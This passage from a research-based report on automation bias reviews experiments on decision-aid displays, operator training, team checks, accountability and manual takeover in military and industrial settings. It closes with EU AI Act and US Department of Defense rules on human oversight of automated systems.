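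The trial provides much less evidence about shooting at the wrong aircraft. The officers rated the basis for assessment highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the paper does not report whether they made fewer such attacks or what happened when the system's assessment was wrong. According to its summary, the system increased confidence and reduced workload, but the results include no direct measure of either.

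The officers looked most at the top half of the screen, which showed the plot and the current readings. They thought the basis for assessment helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They disliked the comparison to normal values, and the designers dropped it from the next version. The trial could not show how much any single module contributed.

### A list that changed officers' orders

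St. John (1998) tested one module, the response manager, separately in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision*. Sixteen naval officers looked at printed pictures of a radar screen, each for up to 15 seconds, and gave orders. Each picture included a list of possible actions, which sometimes covered the full range from monitoring to engaging and sometimes contained only the actions suited to the aircraft's assumed type.

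The officers knew that the lists were only suggestions, but their orders still tended to follow them. When the list for an assumed airliner was short and contained only mild actions, they chose milder actions than when they saw the full list. The lists influenced highly experienced officers as much as the others. The officers' ratings of the aircraft's threat did not change, so the list seems to have directed their attention to certain actions without altering their view of the aircraft.

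This was useful if the aircraft really was an airliner, but if the software had mistaken an attacker for an airliner, the same list could have led officers to do too little. It is less certain that a list tailored to an assumed enemy makes orders more aggressive. It did not in this experiment, although an earlier experiment had found an effect for both types of aircraft.

St. John also showed officers the full list with the suitable actions marked in colour, and they responded much as they did to the full list without colours. Leaving options out had changed their behaviour more than highlighting did. This is a problem for designers, because an omission is also harder for the user to notice.

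### The final Navy trial

The programme's last experiment combined the system with several hours of training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) compared eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random.

They scored each person by combining the team's performance with that person's own rating of the workload:

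efficiency = (performance − workload) ÷ √2

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average, so a positive score means good performance for the effort. The two officers in command scored 0.199 with the system and training and −0.315 without. The other four team members scored −0.049 with the system and training and 0.081 without.

Everyone in a team had the same performance score, so any gap between the commanders and their colleagues must come from workload. Multiplying the gaps by √2 shows that commanders with the system reported about 0.35 standard deviations less workload than their colleagues, while those without it reported about 0.56 more. All six members had the training but only the commanders used the system during the scenarios, which suggests that the equipment, rather than the training, reduced the commanders' workload. Some of the reduction may have come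 from having a screen each, because the two commanders in the comparison teams shared a console.

It is harder to tell whether the system improved the teams' decisions. Johnston, Paris and Smith planned, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, to compare the teamwork of five pilot teams that used the system without the training, but the later paper reports only the two main conditions.

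The efficiency gains were also concentrated in actions that were correct but late. The average score for these was 0.138 with the system and training and −0.180 without. For actions taken on time, the scores were 0.012 and −0.054. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the teams were working more deliberately. A late action is often better than none, but gains in late actions are weak support for using the system when a crew has only a minute.

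### Showing the situation or the action

The Navy's designers mostly used *status displays*, which show the situation, instead of *command displays*, which give the operator instructions. They reasoned that an officer who receives an order to engage must work backwards to find the reasons for it. The response manager combined the two by showing both an action and why the aircraft's distance made that action timely.

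In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared two kinds of computer help in a simulated air-defence task. Some participants saw whether the computer classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and others saw only a recommendation to fire or hold fire. Both kinds of help worked about equally well when they were correct, but wrong recommendations harmed participants' decisions more than wrong classifications did.

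Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern with pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Their aid was a "smart icing system". Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe this idea as using the entire aircraft as an ice sensor, by measuring how ice affects its performance and control. Correct advice matters because a stall caused by ice on the tail requires roughly the opposite response to one caused by ice on the wings.

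Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially if it came as a command or the icing was unfamiliar.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That may be too strict where a command saves vital seconds. Suppose a command display raises correct responses from the status display's 90% to 95% when the aid is right, but lowers them from 60% to 30% when it is wrong. The command display then produces more correct responses overall if the aid is right more than about 86% of the time. If both displays work equally well when the aid is right, as in the 1990 experiment, the status display is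 always better.

A status display does not help when the computer has the situation wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which described the situation but did not order them to fire. They needed to see what that description was based on. If the screen had shown that the computer had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the target, they might have realised that another unanswered query added little.

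### Showing how sure the aid is

An aid can also show the operator how likely it is to be right in a particular case. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots and another icing aid. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed their first response when that response was not working.

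The benefit depends on the aid reporting lower confidence when its label is wrong. The Tornado met Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence figure based on that match might have been high. A confidence figure must also account for the base rate. In the earlier example of an aid that classified 94% of aircraft correctly, only about one "hostile" label in seven was right, so showing "94%" beside each label would have been more misleading than showing no figure.

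*Likelihood alarms* apply the same idea to warnings by using different signals for probable and merely possible problems. In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared them with ordinary alarms while participants also did another task. People with likelihood alarms trusted the system more and did better at both tasks, and they did best when they could also check the raw data. With ordinary alarms, access to the data improved people's responses to alarms but harmed their performance on the other task, because checking took time.

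Enbridge's controllers might have benefited from graded alarms, since perhaps 99 in 100 of their leak alarms were false. Suppose a system marked 80% of real leaks and 10% of false alarms as "likely". About one "likely" alarm in 13 would then be a real leak, compared with one in 450 of the rest. Controllers would know which alarms to investigate first, but one real leak in five would get the lower grade, and they would have more reason than before to ignore it.

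### Breaking a fixation

None of these displays helps a pilot who is not looking at them. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues therefore proposed briefly replacing the display on which a pilot is fixated with a short message about the neglected problem. Unlike an extra alarm, the message does not have to compete with that display for the pilot's attention.

In 2011 they tested the method with people controlling a ground robot. When its battery ran low, the robot started returning to base by itself while its operator was still examining a target. Interrupting the display helped operators notice and understand what the robot was doing.

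The equipment has to detect fixation correctly, because removing a display that a pilot needs could cause an accident. Captain Rogers was concentrating on gunboats his ship was fighting, and blanking his screen at the wrong moment would have been dangerous. Blanking a screen would also not have directly helped the Eastern Air Lines crew, who were looking at a jammed light fitting. A gentler alternative is to move information. In the second version of the Navy system, the buttons for the most urgent tracks change places as priorities change, which Morrison and colleagues expected to discourage fixation. The trial with eight teams used an earlier version, so it did not test this.

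### Explanations and answering first

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Designers of AI aids often add explanations hoping that users will spot faulty reasoning, but an explanation can make a bad answer more persuasive if checking it is as hard as solving the problem.

In maze experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. This agrees with the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the effort. The Navy's basis for assessment could also make checking easier, because an officer can compare a statement that an aircraft is climbing with the plot on the same screen.

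Another approach is to make people think before they accept the computer's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in 2021 with 199 people, who were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, so they may do less for those most inclined to accept an answer without checking.

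Later experiments have produced mixed results. In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues reported that giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance. But extra work can also increase it, as happened when Beck and colleagues made people correct the suggestions they rejected.

People who answer before seeing the computer's answer may still defer to it. In the missile simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, most people changed their initial answer when the robot disagreed. Order effects among Patriot officers suggest that people can also become too attached to their first answer. An officer who has to enter "F-14" before seeing the computer's identification may find it harder to accept that the aircraft is an airliner. Requiring people to answer first, which is meant to stop them from accepting the computer's mistakes, could therefore also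 make them more likely to override it when it is right.

### When the decision lasts a minute

If a crew has one minute, the best designs take almost no time to use. A plot of recent altitude or an arrow for climbing and descending lets the crew see at a glance what they would otherwise have to work out in their heads. They can also use either one to correct a colleague's false report without asking anyone. The Navy's trial supports this kind of display better than any other part of the system, although it tested the system as a whole.

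Officers could also read the evidence for and against a label within a minute if the screen showed only two or three items, such as "no IFF reply" and "flight path also fits a landing aircraft". The Navy's full list would probably take too long to read. The short list would need to appear automatically, since people in a hurry may not open another page. Graded warnings could work too if crews had learned beforehand what each grade meant and how often it was wrong.

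Making crews wait, or answer before they see the computer's advice, is a poor fit for fast decisions. It uses up time that the crew may need for an independent check, and the evidence for it comes from people who had time to wait. Such designs seem more suitable for planning, when staff have hours to decide whether a building belongs on a list of targets.

Commands from a computer make sense in a very short emergency if obeying a false one does little harm. Airliners have a warning that tells pilots to pull up when the plane is about to hit the ground, and an unnecessary climb is usually much safer than a delay. A false command to fire a missile can kill everyone aboard an airliner, so the case for showing a missile crew the situation and the evidence is much stronger.

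A good display cannot correct an error in its input data. On the launcher that shot down Flight 752, a plot, a list of evidence and a confidence figure would all have used the same wrong bearings. To catch that error, someone would have had to compare the display with an outside reference before the operator's 45 seconds began.

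## Trials of training, teamwork and rules

Equipment can take years to replace, so navies, airlines and plant owners also try to reduce these errors by changing how they train, staff and instruct their crews. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly on students.

### Meeting the failures in training

Instructors can tell trainees that an aid sometimes fails or let them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using an earlier version of the life-support simulation with 24 engineering students. They warned every student that the aid could fail and needed checking. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during practice.

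In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had experienced missed alarms in practice, 18% overlooked this fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. The students with the extra practice had also checked the readings about a third more often when no alarm was sounding. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well. By then the second group had learned the same lesson from one real failure, so the training mainly let students learn it in practice, where missing a fault did no harm.

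The practice did not help with the aid's other kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by their research group, in which students met wrong diagnoses in practice. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the readings more often in quiet periods. About 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to Manzey and colleagues. That is five of 24 people, too few to show whether the practice reduced errors as well as improving the checks.

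The 88-student experiment described earlier provides better evidence on errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report that students who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session were much less likely to follow another at the end. The difference is only just statistically significant.

| What students met first | Effect on checking | Effect on later errors |
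|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms, in practice | More looking in quiet periods; no change in checks of diagnoses | 18% overlooked the next missed alarm, against 80%; no change in wrong diagnoses followed |
| Wrong diagnoses, in practice | More thorough checks of diagnoses; no more looking in quiet periods | Too few errors to tell |
| One wrong diagnosis, at the start of the session | 97% of necessary readings opened, against 92% | 2 of 44 followed the next wrong diagnosis, against 9 of 44 |

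At most about two hours passed between the first wrong diagnosis and the second, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. A crew might face a real failure years after training.

If the benefit is this specific, practising with one kind of failure probably would not prepare crews for another, so they need to practise with each kind that their equipment can produce. A Patriot crew would have to see a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile, and an Aegis crew would have to work with IFF replies that stay on the screen after they are out of date.

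Too many failures in training could also make people trust an aid too little. The aid missed one fault in five during practice, and a crew that expected the same rate from equipment that fails once in a thousand times might waste time on checks or reject correct warnings. Bahner and colleagues do not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so we cannot tell from their results whether the training increased disuse.

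### Looking for the weak point in a story

A crew that has met false labels knows that labels can be wrong, but still has to work out whether a particular label is wrong. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe a course from the Navy's TADMUS programme that teaches naval officers to question their own assessments. They based the course on interviews with officers about nine incidents in which someone had to decide whether to engage an aircraft or ship of unknown intent.

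The course follows the recognition theory's account of how experienced officers reach a first assessment, and teaches them to look for three kinds of weakness in that assessment.

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| A gap: the evidence does not bear on the question | The way an aircraft flies suggests that it is military, but not whether it means to attack |
| A conflict: the evidence points both ways | It is heading for the ship, but slowly, as if on a routine patrol |
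| An untested assumption | Its turn towards the ship looks hostile, until someone realises that it is too far away to have detected the ship |

The officer responds by collecting more data, recalling something relevant or changing an assumption. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than calculating the odds, because a calculation averages conflicting evidence, whereas an experienced officer may use the conflict to find a mistaken belief. The *Vincennes* received two IFF replies, for example, and in the earlier calculation the civil one simply weakened the case for an F-14. An officer trained in this way might have asked how both replies could be real, and one answer was that they came from different aircraft. But the crew had another answer, that an Iranian F-14 was using a civil code, and the method does not guarantee that an officer will choose the right one.

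Officers also learn to use the "quick test" to decide when to stop thinking and act. They keep thinking only if the delay is acceptable, the situation is uncertain or unfamiliar, and a mistake would be serious. This is close to the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have met the last two conditions but might reasonably have judged the delay unacceptable.

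Cohen and colleagues tested the course on active-duty officers at two Navy training facilities. Other researchers have found benefits from similar instruction. *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* describes two field studies in which everyone did the same exercises but only half received the instruction. Those who received it made better decisions in both studies. In the more realistic study, they did better on problems they had not practised.

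Officers who learn to doubt their own assessments may abandon sound ones. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested for this in an experiment for the US Army, reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*. The training did not reduce officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them overreact to new information. This suggests that such training may not cause disuse, although the officers were assessing a battlefield rather than deciding whether to accept a computer's label.

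### Stress and coordination

TADMUS also developed stress-exposure training. Trainees first learn how stress affects people, then practise ways of coping with it, and finally do their own job while instructors add noise, time pressure and other strains. In 1996, Teri Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies of a closely related method, with 1,837 participants, and found that it lowered anxiety and improved performance under stress.

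If the stress theory is right, this training should help most with fixation caused by fear, and less when people calmly follow a computer, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did.

Team training instead aims to get information to the person who needs it. In 1999 Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported that teams performed better after learning to adapt their coordination when they were busy, partly by passing on information before anyone asked for it. On the *Vincennes*, though, the tactical information coordinator was already volunteering information at every opportunity, and the information was wrong, so faster communication also spreads false reports unless someone checks them.

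The Navy's final trial combined training with the new display. Members of the trained teams who did not use the display did no better than their counterparts in untrained teams, so the trial provides no evidence that the training helped by itself.

### Explaining the bias and adding a second person

A much cheaper measure is to explain automation bias to operators and tell them to check the aid's messages. Skitka tried this with 144 students, who did the same steering and monitoring task as in her earlier experiment. She told one group that they could check the messages against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. She told the third group that they must check too, after explaining omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every message.

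Students who were told that they could check followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about automation bias followed 2.59. The difference between the first and last groups is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. The "Verify" prompt had no effect.

Skitka reports that the explanation worked significantly better than the order to check, but her figures make this doubtful. She gives a test statistic of 12.80 for the differences among the three groups. If the groups were equal in size, the averages and spreads she reports imply a value of about 3.8. That still suggests the training mattered, but the gap between the averages for the explanation and the order, 3.31 and 2.59, could easily be due to chance.

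Skitka, Mosier and Burdick confirm in the journal version of the study that the explanation did not reduce omission errors. One reason may be that a missing message, unlike a wrong one, gives people no moment at which to remember the advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means eliminate, because the students who knew about the bias still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

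The same experiment tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight students worked alone and the other 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map, and also worked through a sheet of multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors of each kind as people working alone.

This is surprising if each person checks independently. Across the experiment, students missed on average 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to report, or about 31%. If two people each miss 31% independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a pair should overlook roughly 0.6 of the six events.

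Skitka's suggested explanation is *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work. She cites an earlier study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Doing arithmetic must also have taken some of the co-pilot's attention away from the gauges.

Two people who share a display are also likely to miss the same things. Suppose the screen looks so normal during 20% of faults that nobody notices them, and each person independently misses one in eight of the rest. One person will then miss 30% of all faults. Two people will miss about 21%, rather than the 9% expected if all their errors were independent. Adding more people cannot bring the figure below 20%. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* took turns on watch, but they all relied on the same GPS receiver.

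A second person is more useful if they have a different source of information, such as the Loran-C set on that ship. Reaching a conclusion before hearing the first person's should also help, since the commanders on the *Vincennes* started from a label that a colleague had already announced. Skitka's experiment included neither arrangement, so her results do not show that second opinions are useless.

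There is less evidence from professional crews. Skitka and her colleagues at NASA found that pairs of pilots in a simulator also showed automation bias, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. Pairs may therefore still do better than single pilots.

### Holding people responsible

People might check more carefully if they know they will have to explain their decisions. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The kind of responsibility matters because an operator who has to answer for speed, for example, has a reason to skip checks.

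A smaller experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave a similar result. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

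Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professionals may already feel so responsible for their passengers that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they were accountable. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

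Accountability could increase disuse if an organisation punishes one kind of error more than another. An officer who expects a court martial for firing because of a false label, but no blame for hesitating over a correct one, has good reason to distrust every label. After the attack on the *Stark*, American captains in the Gulf had the opposite incentive.

### Handing the task back

Another countermeasure is to switch the automation off for a while and have the operator do the task by hand. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a flight simulation like that of the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automatic routine monitoring the engines. All the participants were poor at noticing the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. The researchers then had some of them monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes before the routine took over again.

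These participants noticed significantly more failures over the remaining 40 minutes than those whose routine had stayed on throughout. It made no clear difference whether everyone in a group took over the task or only those who had been monitoring badly.

This agrees with the attention theory, because doing the task by hand makes people look at the gauges again. They may also have learned what a malfunction looks like.

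The method depends on timing. An air-defence crew could identify tracks by hand during a quiet watch, but giving them that job during an attack would add to their workload when they were least able to handle more. Handing a task back every hour would also do little to help a crew whose aid fails in a way that manual work never reveals, such as by mislabelling a type of missile they have never seen.

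### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

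These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in listed fields, such as policing and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not have applied to any of the shootdowns. It also leaves airliners largely to existing aviation law.

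Skitka's experiment gives some support to the awareness requirement, since people who knew about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but it gives none for omission errors. Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because two officers looking together at one match on one screen would be much like Skitka's pairs.

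US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also calls for realistic testing, operator training and controls that operators can readily understand.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, as well as weapons that engage only targets chosen by an operator. The directive therefore relies on the operator as a safeguard even in the kind of fast defence that went wrong with Patriot. It applies to weapons, so it offers much less guidance on planning tools such as Maven, which can influence the choice of a target without firing at it.

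### What human approval adds

Some rules and policies require only that a person approve what the computer recommends. There is little evidence that this works by itself. In the closest thing to a direct trial, Skitka told students to check every message, and they still obeyed more than half of the wrong instructions, although accurate gauges were on the same screen. The crew that shot down the Tornado also approved the engagement themselves.

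Approval stops some errors when people have their own evidence. In the 56-student life-support experiment, 24 of 42 students rejected the wrong diagnosis, and officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after examining the intelligence report more closely. A requirement for approval can also establish who is legally responsible, which may make the requirement worthwhile even if it prevents few mistakes.

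The approver's own errors also matter. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong. An approver who catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 1% of the right ones will stop five errors and block about ten sound recommendations. That is well worth doing if each error would destroy an airliner and each mistaken rejection causes a few minutes' delay. It may not be if the recommendations are to shoot down incoming missiles, since a mistaken rejection could let a missile through.

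An organisation could measure both figures during exercises by mixing known false recommendations with the real ones, then counting how many false ones its staff approve and how many correct ones they reject. Airports already use a similar test, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them.
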